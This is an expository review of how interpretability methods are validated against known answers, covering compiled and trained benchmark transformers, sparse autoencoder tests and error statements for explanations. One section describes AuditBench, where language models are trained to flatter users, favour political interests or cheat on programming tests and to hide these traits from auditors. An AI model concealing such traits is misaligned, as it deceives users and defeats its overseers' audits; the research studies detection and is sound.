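*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For each position, a select-aggregate operation selects which positions to read from and averages their values, as an attention head does.

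Their main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks over the current position and all earlier ones. For the input "xacx", this gives:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps.

1. Draw the program as a graph, in which the tokens lead to the marks and the marks lead to the averages.
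2. List the values each variable can take. A mark is 0 or 1, and with at most three tokens the average is 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. Translate each operation separately. The marking becomes an MLP block, and the averaging becomes an attention head that gives equal weight to the current position and every earlier one.
4. Assign the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers alternate, starting with attention, so the marking goes in the first MLP layer and the averaging in the second attention layer. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing.
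5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. This network has 14, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the average.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

A method that looks for circuits should find the first MLP layer, the second attention layer, and their connections to the input, the output and each other. Anything else it reports is a false positive.

However, compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. A method could do well on them because of this simpler structure, or badly because its designers tuned it for trained networks.

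### Training a network to follow a given circuit

InterpBench, the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues built, contains 86 small transformers that learned their weights by training. Of these, 85 follow the circuits of compiled programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit. The training pairs each component V of the known circuit with a component Π(V) of the new network. It then runs both on an input b, replaces the paired components' activations with their values from another input s, and penalises any difference between the outputs:

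$$L_{\text{circuit}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(H(b;\, V \leftarrow s),\ N(b;\, \Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here H is the network with the known circuit and N is the network in training.

This penalty alone is not enough. Suppose the circuit computes 3x + 2, and the new network adds up the outputs of three components, of which only A belongs to the circuit. Training might produce A = 3x, B = x and C = 2 − x. The sum is right, and replacing A's value with the one from s gives 3s + 2, as it should. But B and C still respond to the input, and replacing B alone changes the output by s − b. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, for any component W outside the circuit whose replacement makes the answer wrong:

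$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N(b;\, W \leftarrow s)\big)$$

where $y_b$ is the correct answer for b. The penalty rules out B = x and C = 2 − x but allows B = 0 and C = 2. They trained their main networks until both conditions held on all the validation examples.

Even when researchers build a mechanism into a network themselves, they know it only relative to a type of intervention. If a component has a constant output, like C = 2, replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 2. In InterpBench, zero ablation revealed effects outside the circuits. In one network, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but they also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

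### Scores of circuit-discovery methods

A common score for these tests is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge inside the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 networks. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). If each of these two methods received a random network from the benchmark, ACDC would score higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison of the two, which relied on circuits found by hand, was inconclusive. Plain EAP did poorly, but this may be partly an artefact of the networks' very small gradients, which handicap methods that depend on gradients. The gradients may have been small because training continued until the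 conditions were met perfectly.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, ran a wider comparison, mostly on ordinary language models whose true circuits nobody knows. For these they measure how closely circuits of many sizes match the full network:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges, and f is its faithfulness, which is 1 if it matches the full network and 0 if it does no better than a network with everything ablated. A lower CMD (circuit-model distance) is better. They also include one network with a known circuit, an IOI network built in the same way as InterpBench's. These are some of the results for IOI:

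| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, values from changed prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
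| EAP-IG, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 Small but did worse than guessing on the known circuit, where it usually ranked edges outside the circuit above edges inside it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it scores each edge separately, which can mispredict the effect of removing many edges together. The version of EAP that uses average values had ten times the CMD of the other version on GPT-2 Small, but a slightly higher AUROC on the known circuit. A circuit that reproduces the outputs well therefore doesn't necessarily contain the right edges, though small differences in AUROC mean little with only one known circuit.

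A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a concept, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers swap the features that supposedly hold the concept between two inputs and check whether the output changes as predicted. Averaged over layers, the predictions for science questions in Gemma 2 were right 76% of the time for a method trained with knowledge of the concept, 63% for selected neurons and 54% for selected SAE features. However, it is only a hypothesis that the network represents the concept being tested. No method convincingly located a carry digit for addition in Gemma 2, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not have one.

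*MIB* later became the basis of a competition. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the best ways to improve circuits included combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

### Sparse autoencoders and planted features

Testing an SAE requires activations whose true features are known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites an early attempt by Karvonen, Wright and others, who used models of Othello and chess. The board state gives researchers a list of properties to look for, but a network might store the board in some other form. Synthetic activations avoid this problem because researchers generate them from features they chose.

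Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them, with random strengths, to make each activation. They gave every SAE the right dictionary size and number of active features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

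In a more realistic version, the most common features were up to 20,000 times as common as the rarest. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Variance explained therefore couldn't be used to tell which SAE had recovered the most features, partly because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations under this distribution, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the rest.

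Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted features more like those people expect in language models. Some of the 16,384 features are correlated, and many form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They trained SAEs with 4,096 features and measured how well each SAE feature detected its closest true feature, using F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of occurrences detected. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the right answers averaged 0.974.

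Matryoshka SAEs also had poor reconstructions. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but matched the true features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, the variance explained by Matching Pursuit SAEs rose while their match with the true features got worse. A researcher who chose between the two types by reconstruction error would choose Matching Pursuit, the one that matched the true features less well.

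An F1 of 0.88 is compatible with a recovery rate of 7% to 9% because the two figures measure different things. The F1 is an average over the SAE's own features, and an SAE with 4,096 features can match at most a quarter of 16,384 true features. Random directions also overlap more in 100 dimensions than in the 768 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used, which makes them harder to separate. Recovery also depends on sparsity, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports, from theory and synthetic tests, that SAEs generally fail to recover every feature unless the true features are extremely sparse. A single recovery rate therefore cannot serve as the error of SAEs in general.

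### Random baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. If a score measures what an SAE has learned, these versions should do much worse. The main results were:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
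| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the 0.79 comes from a version that could still learn a good deal. Training could turn each decoder vector away from its random starting direction as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at or above 0.8. That is enough for a vector to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a useful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

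When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder vectors completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58. The score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. But this version still matched the fully trained SAE at detecting concepts from a single feature (both scored 0.70 at one setting). In a dictionary of over 70,000 features, some will match a concept by chance, so success at detecting concepts is the weakest of these kinds of evidence that an SAE has learned the network's features.

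Researchers can also use planted features to test the scores. Chanin built a perfect SAE out of the true features and ran several standard benchmarks on it. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when an experimenter removes selected features. At its usual setting, it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the experimenter removed 500 features instead of 10, SAEs with more accurate features tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64). Sparse probing, which tests how well a few features detect a concept, did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts within the dictionary's range. But on one version of sparse probing, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, while their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

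### Language models with a planted trait

Synthetic activations and tiny transformers are very different from the systems people most want to understand. In another kind of test, researchers train a large language model to have a hidden trait. Investigators who don't know the trait then try to find it, with and without an explanation tool.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 traits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each trait, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that describe the trait. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each run, and another language model judged whether any was right.

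With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful tool, which generated many fragments of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment. On models with the stronger concealment, these tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. The researchers had developed their tools on models with the weaker concealment, which may explain part of the difference.

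SAEs made a large difference in one case. The agent found a model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without them and in 8 of 16 with them. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about specific policies, and the model's answers revealed its opposition. But this was one of the 12 models used to develop the tools, and two tools that don't look inside the model succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

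An investigator can guess a model's behaviour correctly even if the features are mislabelled or no one has identified the steps that produce the behaviour, because a vague or partly wrong explanation can still lead to a good question. Tests like this would be unlikely to detect the kind of error in the XOR example, where a transcoder gave the right outputs by the wrong steps.

An agent's failure to find a trait also doesn't show that its tool failed. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

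Researchers also need to check that a model shows the trait planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with criteria fixed in advance, and only 7 passed. To pass, a model had to show its trait on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all of their Llama models showed their traits more than the original model did, but this condition is much easier to meet.

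### Transfer to ordinary networks

The main objection to all these tests is that a constructed network may be easier to explain than an ordinary one, or may simply be different. Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a small network with one simple task is unlikely to succeed on a large one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument for synthetic activations, which are designed to satisfy the assumption that features are directions. This argument gives a reason to doubt methods that fail the tests, but it does not show that methods that pass will work on ordinary networks. It also assumes that the failure is not caused by a peculiarity of the constructed network, and the tiny gradients in InterpBench may cause such failures.

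Another reply is that the constructed networks resemble real ones. The weights of InterpBench's networks are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and ACDC's results on ordinary networks are closer to its results on InterpBench than to its results on compiled networks. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including the strong results of Matryoshka SAEs despite their poor reconstructions. The resemblance is encouraging, but *SynthSAEBench* warns of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

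The most direct evidence on transfer is discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted and changed the prompt to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. The agent did no better with SAEs or two other tools that read activations than it did by reading the conversation alone. This held for two networks and for agents based on three families of models.

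Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tools had helped with planted traits. Narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that have nothing to do with the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. A natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, and it is hard to work out which part matters. One of the tools describes activations in plain language, and its descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

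The two kinds of test also set different tasks, since one involves finding an unknown trait and the other involves predicting the effect of a known change. Some effects may be impossible to predict without making the change. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that alter activations, since using these would come close to running the experiment. Their result is therefore strong evidence against assuming that success on planted traits carries over, but weaker evidence that the tools are useless on ordinary models.

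### Requirements for a full validation

A full validation would need a known answer, a realistic network, a blind test, controls for false positives and a reported error rate. None of the tests above combines all five. InterpBench has known mechanisms and counts false positives, but its networks are tiny and its circuits are public. AuditBench uses a large model and an investigator that doesn't know the trait, but the mechanism behind each trait is unknown. Wrong guesses also don't lower its success rate. An agent that knew the list of 14 traits could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, which is more often than the investigator succeeds with the best tool.

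One design would be to train 40 large networks, 20 with a particular mechanism and 20 without it but otherwise trained in the same way. The experimenters would first check by intervention that the mechanism is present in the first group and absent from the second. Investigators who don't know which networks have the mechanism would then describe it or report that they found none. The score would count both the steps they got right and the steps they invented.

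The controls matter because false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose 50 of 1,000 networks have a harmful trait, and a method detects it 58% of the time but also falsely flags 10% of harmless networks. It will flag 29 harmful networks and 95 harmless ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings will be right. Twenty controls would give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even if the method flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

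## Whether explanations should be published with error statements

Tests with known answers show how well an explanation method works in general, but readers of a particular explanation seldom see the results. An error statement would put an estimate of the error next to the explanation, as an error bar does for a measurement. The case for this is strong when the reader is an engineer, scientist or auditor who can act on the estimate. It is less certain for other readers, because few experiments have tested whether such statements help them.

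### The case for reporting

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue that most explanation methods produce something like a scientific model, which is accurate only within some range. Newtonian physics is good enough for most everyday engineering, but GPS satellites would be too inaccurate without general relativity. The limits of Newtonian physics do little harm because engineers know where it fails. Someone given a linear explanation of a loan decision usually doesn't know where that explanation fails.

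Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a classification from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided the properties of a model into those known to match the real thing, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. For the loan explanation, the first group might include the effect of a small change in income, and the second any interaction between income and debt. The third might include everything about self-employed applicants, if there were none in the test data. They think people need all three kinds of information before they can trust an approximation. They want its limits documented and explained to the people a decision affects. This includes which inputs the approximation covers and why the developers chose them.

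Faculty makes a similar argument from physics, where approximations are common but physicists check that the error is small. For example, the textbook formula for the period of a pendulum assumes small swings. It is off by about 0.2% for swings of 10 degrees to either side and about 7% for swings of 60 degrees, and a physicist can calculate both errors in advance. Faculty concludes that nobody should use an approximation of unknown quality. Taken literally, that rule would exclude most explanations of large networks, because some of their errors can't yet be estimated. A more practical rule is to publish the errors that can be estimated and list the ones that can't.

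Regulation has made the problem more pressing. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an article in the AI assurance newsletter The Burden of Proof, describes companies that put SHAP plots and saliency maps in their technical documents as evidence of compliance. It argues that they should document the assumptions behind an explanation as carefully as those behind any other safety evidence. One example is attention maps, which highlight the words a transformer gave the most weight. In 2022 experiments by Liu and others, 28% to 48% of the most-attended features had the opposite effect on the output from what a reader would assume, and an ordinary attention map does not show this. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) adds that explanations can conceal critical limitations even when nobody intends to deceive.

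Developers can avoid some of the problem by choosing explanations that need no approximation. Mittelstadt and colleagues favour contrastive explanations, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been £45,000". Anyone with access to the network can check that statement with a single run. But usually many such statements are true, and the developer has to choose which to give. An applicant who can't raise their income might have got the loan by paying off a debt, so an accurate statement about income can still leave out what matters most to them.

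### Current practice

No one seems to have systematically counted how many papers or software packages report the error of their explanations. The Burden of Proof states that practitioners rarely measure the gap between a LIME surrogate and the network, and that LIME's standard output doesn't show it. Similarly, Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the field generally avoided testing its approximations.

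A few explanations are published with error statements that cover only some of the error. The shapr package prints a standard deviation for each Shapley value, and Anthropic's attribution graphs include nodes for the part of the computation they don't explain.

Researchers do report error bars for their experiments, which help other researchers judge how reliable a comparison between methods is. A checklist in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) includes questions about whether the paper gives error bars for its main experiments, how they were calculated, and whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. These error bars don't show a patient or loan applicant how accurate a particular explanation is, but authors who can answer such questions about their experiments could answer many of them about their explanations.

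### Objections to error statements

#### A single number can mislead

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, explained a classifier of offensive tweets by highlighting four words in each tweet. To measure fidelity, they deleted all the other words and ran the classifier again. Its answer stayed the same for 98% of tweets. When they chose the four words at random, it stayed the same for 74%. A reader who saw only "74% fidelity" would probably think the explanation was fairly good, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Publishing the score of a random explanation next to the score of the real one would prevent this mistake.

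An average can also hide large differences between groups. Subhash and colleagues call the absence of such differences homogeneity. Suppose a surrogate matches a network's decisions for 98% of 900 applicants from one group and 60% of 100 applicants from another. Readers who see only its overall fidelity, 94.2%, would learn almost nothing about its fidelity for the second group. Developers could solve this by publishing a figure for each group, as long as they know which groups to compare.

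Which error matters also depends on how the explanation is used. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant may waste months if the explanation lists a change that makes no difference. The scientist can rule out such false leads but might never discover an interaction that the explanation leaves out. So an error statement should give the applicant the rate of false positives and the scientist the rate of omissions.

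#### The true value may be undefined

An attribution has an error only relative to a stated definition of contribution, so it makes sense to begin an error statement with that definition. Once the publisher has specified the output, the baseline and the formula, the sampling and numerical errors are as well defined as those of any other calculation.

The effect of choosing a different definition is harder to express as an error. Faculty says there is generally no way to estimate how much assuming independent features changes an explanation. But where an analyst can calculate the Shapley values with and without the assumption, as Faculty did for its census data, a publisher can print both. In the earlier example of a generator and its warning light, the generator's value would be 0.9 with the assumption and 0.45 without it, so a reader would see that the definition matters.

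This answer doesn't apply to mechanism mismatch. Nobody has a general way to measure how far a circuit's steps differ from those of a large language model, so an accurate error statement for most circuits would list this error as unknown.

#### Error estimates cost computing time

Error statements vary widely in how much computation they need. An analyst can calculate the standard error of a sampled Shapley value from draws already made, and the completeness check for integrated gradients takes two runs of the network. Finding a circuit again on 100 resamples takes about 100 times as long as finding it once. Guaranteed error bounds are even harder to compute. The Burden of Proof cites a proof that calculating exact SHAP values is, in general, as hard as some of the hardest counting problems in computer science. Engineers face a similar difficulty, and their journals accept estimates instead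 of guaranteed bounds.

Whether an error estimate is worth its cost depends on what people do with it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by how much it improves decisions, and the same standard suits error statements. Suppose an engineer has 100 explanations, of which 20 are wrong. Acting on a wrong one costs £1,000, and checking one by experiment costs £100. Acting on all of them unchecked would cost £20,000, and checking all of them would cost £10,000. If an error estimate flags 30 explanations, including 16 of the wrong ones, checking those 30 costs £3,000 and acting on the four missed errors costs £4,000. The total of £7,000 is £3,000 less than the cost of checking everything, so the estimate is worth up to £3,000.

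A poor error estimate can be worse than none. An estimate that flagged 30 explanations at random would catch only six of the wrong ones on average. An engineer who relied on it would face a total cost of £17,000, more than if they had ignored it and checked every explanation.

#### A useful explanation may be deliberately inexact

Scientists often distort things on purpose, and philosophers call these distortions idealisations. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they never interacted, and the London Tube map straightens the lines. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) applies the idea to explanations of AI and discusses Fleisher's (2022) argument that methods such as LIME are idealisations, because they simplify the network and draw attention to the features that made a difference. On this view, low fidelity isn't necessarily a fault.

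Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem but thinks some distortions are harmful. In 2021 a Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution and, to reduce computation, assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres. Deposits from farms spread much farther in the model, so it overestimated farms' share of the pollution. The assumption was later dropped.

The theory Sullivan uses allows a model to distort only what makes no difference to the result. One way to test an explanation against this standard is to remove every combination of the features it marks as irrelevant and check that the network's decision never changes. In the earlier A OR B example, an explanation built by removing one feature at a time fails this test. It marks both A and B as irrelevant, but removing both changes the output.

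Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied this test to LIME or SHAP. Han and colleagues came close when they altered the lowest-ranked features, although they didn't try every combination. Sullivan concluded from other evidence that both methods often fail as idealisations. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the network on only about 85% of cases, and LIME often scored lower.

The argument from idealisation is a good reply to anyone who demands that explanations have no error, but it is a weak argument against stating the error. Physicists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know it works at low pressure and high temperature and can calculate the correction for other conditions. Sullivan also counts an explanation as successful only if its users recognise its limited scope.

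### Experiments on people

#### Noticing a poor explanation

Error statements would be unnecessary if people could see for themselves that an explanation was poor. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted wavy curves into two classes. A peak or valley, hidden among random fluctuations of similar size, determined each curve's class. A heatmap showed which part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. The researchers shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, with a different group of participants for each level. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, where guessing would be right half the time.

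| Overlap with the true location | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants did worse with explanations that were 85% correct than with fully correct ones, but that difference could be due to chance. The further drop in performance at 70% was statistically significant. At 70%, most of the highlighted area was still right, yet participants did little better than guessing. Labelling such an explanation "70% correct" would make it seem much more useful than it was.

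Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the heatmap was fully correct. This suggests that people given a poor explanation can't rely on their own impression of it, which is a good reason to tell them it is poor. But nearly everyone in the two lowest groups scored close to 50%, which weakens this evidence because a relationship between ratings and accuracy is hard to detect when accuracy varies so little.

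Papenmeier and colleagues found that people sometimes react to bad explanations. They analysed responses from 286 people, who each classified 15 tweets alone and then again with a classifier's help. When the classifier was 76% accurate, the average trust score was 2.6 with faithful highlights or none, and 2.2 with random highlights. When it was 97% accurate, the score was 2.7 with either kind of highlights and 3.0 with none.

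Faithful highlights may also have made people too willing to follow the better classifier. When it was wrong and participants had initially been right, they switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. Each person had about one chance to do this, so the percentages are rough. But *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. Stating that an explanation has high fidelity could strengthen this effect if readers take it to mean that the answer is right.

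#### Showing the uncertainty

None of these experiments told participants how accurate the explanations were. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) came closer, because one version of its display showed how uncertain each attribution was as a result of noise in some of the chemical measurements. Participants estimated the quality of wines and decided whether to accept or reject them, with help from a model and an attribution for each chemical property. The analysis covered 131 people.

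Showing the uncertainty had no significant effect on trust, confidence or the quality of decisions, but it increased the time spent on each wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. Another version shrank the attributions of noisy measurements and shifted the credit to other properties. This raised the average trust rating from 1.35 to 1.92, where 1 meant "slightly agree" and 2 meant "agree". Wang and colleagues recommend reducing the uncertainty in this way before showing it, but they acknowledge that some users may wrongly conclude that a property hardly affects the model.

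This is weak evidence against error statements. The uncertainty came from the measurements, not from the explanation method. The researchers also made sure the model performed well on every wine, so the study could not test whether error statements help people reject bad explanations, which is their main benefit.

Their interviews do reveal a risk that people will use an error bar to keep the belief they started with. One participant believed that a wine's low level of vinegar taint should raise its score, but the attribution was −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0. She took the uncertainty to mean that she could add a point.

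Research on other kinds of uncertainty gives mixed results. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people were less confident in their decisions when forecasts were shown with their uncertainty. This isn't necessarily harmful, since confidence wasn't significantly related to performance. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared contrastive explanations that gave a single value with ones that gave a range. Only the ranges made people rely on the AI significantly more than no explanation did, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features.

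Mistakes in an error statement can also reduce trust. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) labelled a chatbot's answers with high or low confidence. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had a high-confidence label than when a right answer had a low one. Several participants wanted to know what the scores were based on, and one asked for the doubtful part of the answer to be highlighted.

General warnings seem to do little. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged whether to trust a model that they would not have trusted if they had seen how it worked. Misleading explanations led many to trust it, despite a clear warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. A specific statement, such as "this explanation may omit features that the model uses", might have worked better, but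 the study didn't test one.

Where a warning appears may also matter. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations slightly more often and the underlying evidence slightly less often. They are therefore more likely to see a warning inside the explanation than one in a technical appendix.

### Official requirements

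*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the official document that deals most directly with the error of explanations. Its principle of "explanation accuracy" is that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process that produced it. The document distinguishes this from the accuracy of the output, since a system can give a right answer and a wrong explanation. The principles are voluntary and set no minimum accuracy. NIST's broader *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists explainability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

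Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output. Article 86, as adopted in 2024, gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision. Neither article mentions a measured error for the explanation.

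The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes ways to make AI systems explainable to different groups of people. It offers guidance on choosing methods, unlike the rules of the engineering journals that reject papers without an error estimate.

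The Burden of Proof cites Rao's work as evidence that no regulation can require powerful AI together with simple and accurate explanations. Rao's main theorem shows only that a simpler explanation must be wrong on at least one input. The theorem is compatible with a rule that requires companies to state an explanation's error but doesn't require that error to be zero.

### A model error statement

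Suppose a bank's network predicts the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. The bank reports that one applicant's income lowered the prediction by 12 percentage points. The error statement might read as follows, with invented figures.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Integrated gradient of the default probability for income, along a straight line, averaged over last year's 20,000 applicants as baselines |
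| Result | −12.0 percentage points |
| Inputs covered | This applicant only, with the current version of the network |
| Sampling error | Standard error of 0.6 points, from 400 baselines chosen at random |
| Numerical error | About 0.03 points, from doubling the number of steps |
| Other baselines | −7.5 points if the baselines include only approved applicants |
| Untested assumptions | The network behaves sensibly for the unusual mixtures of income and debt that lie between the baselines and this applicant |
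| Known-answer tests | Average error of 0.5 points on 200 additive networks with the same settings, compared with 9 points for random scores |

The sampling error follows from the spread of the results. If the attributions for individual baselines have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is 12/√400 = 0.6 points, and the 95% interval for the result runs from about −13.2 to −10.8.

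Suppose the attribution was −11.88 points with 64 steps and −11.97 with 128. The midpoint rule has order 2, so the remaining numerical error is about a third of the change, or 0.03 points. Combining it with the sampling error by the GUM's rule gives √(0.6² + 0.03²), which rounds to 0.6. Adding steps would therefore waste computing, but using four times as many baselines would halve the total error.

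Using only approved applicants as baselines changes the result by 4.5 points, more than seven times the standard error. A reader who saw only "−12.0 ± 0.6" would not know this. The two sets of baselines compare the applicant with different groups, so the change is not an error. An applicant who wants to know how they compare with successful applicants needs the figure based only on approved applicants.

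The known-answer tests support the calculation but not the assumptions. A standard error of 0.6 alone produces an average error of about 0.5, so the tests showed no sign of other mistakes. But the tests used additive networks, which have no interactions between features, and the bank's network may have many. A more demanding test would use networks with known interactions of realistic strength.

With some changes, the same lines would suit other explanations. For a circuit, the sampling line could give the average overlap between circuits found on resampled prompts, for which Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum of 0.8. For a transcoder, the known-answer line might have to be "No test exists for a network of this size."

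The applicant probably doesn't need the table. In a short version, the bank could tell the applicant that income was one of the main reasons for the low predicted risk, that the comparison is with all of last year's applicants, and that the figure does not predict what would happen if the applicant's income changed. The bank could give the full statement to its auditors and to any applicant who asks.
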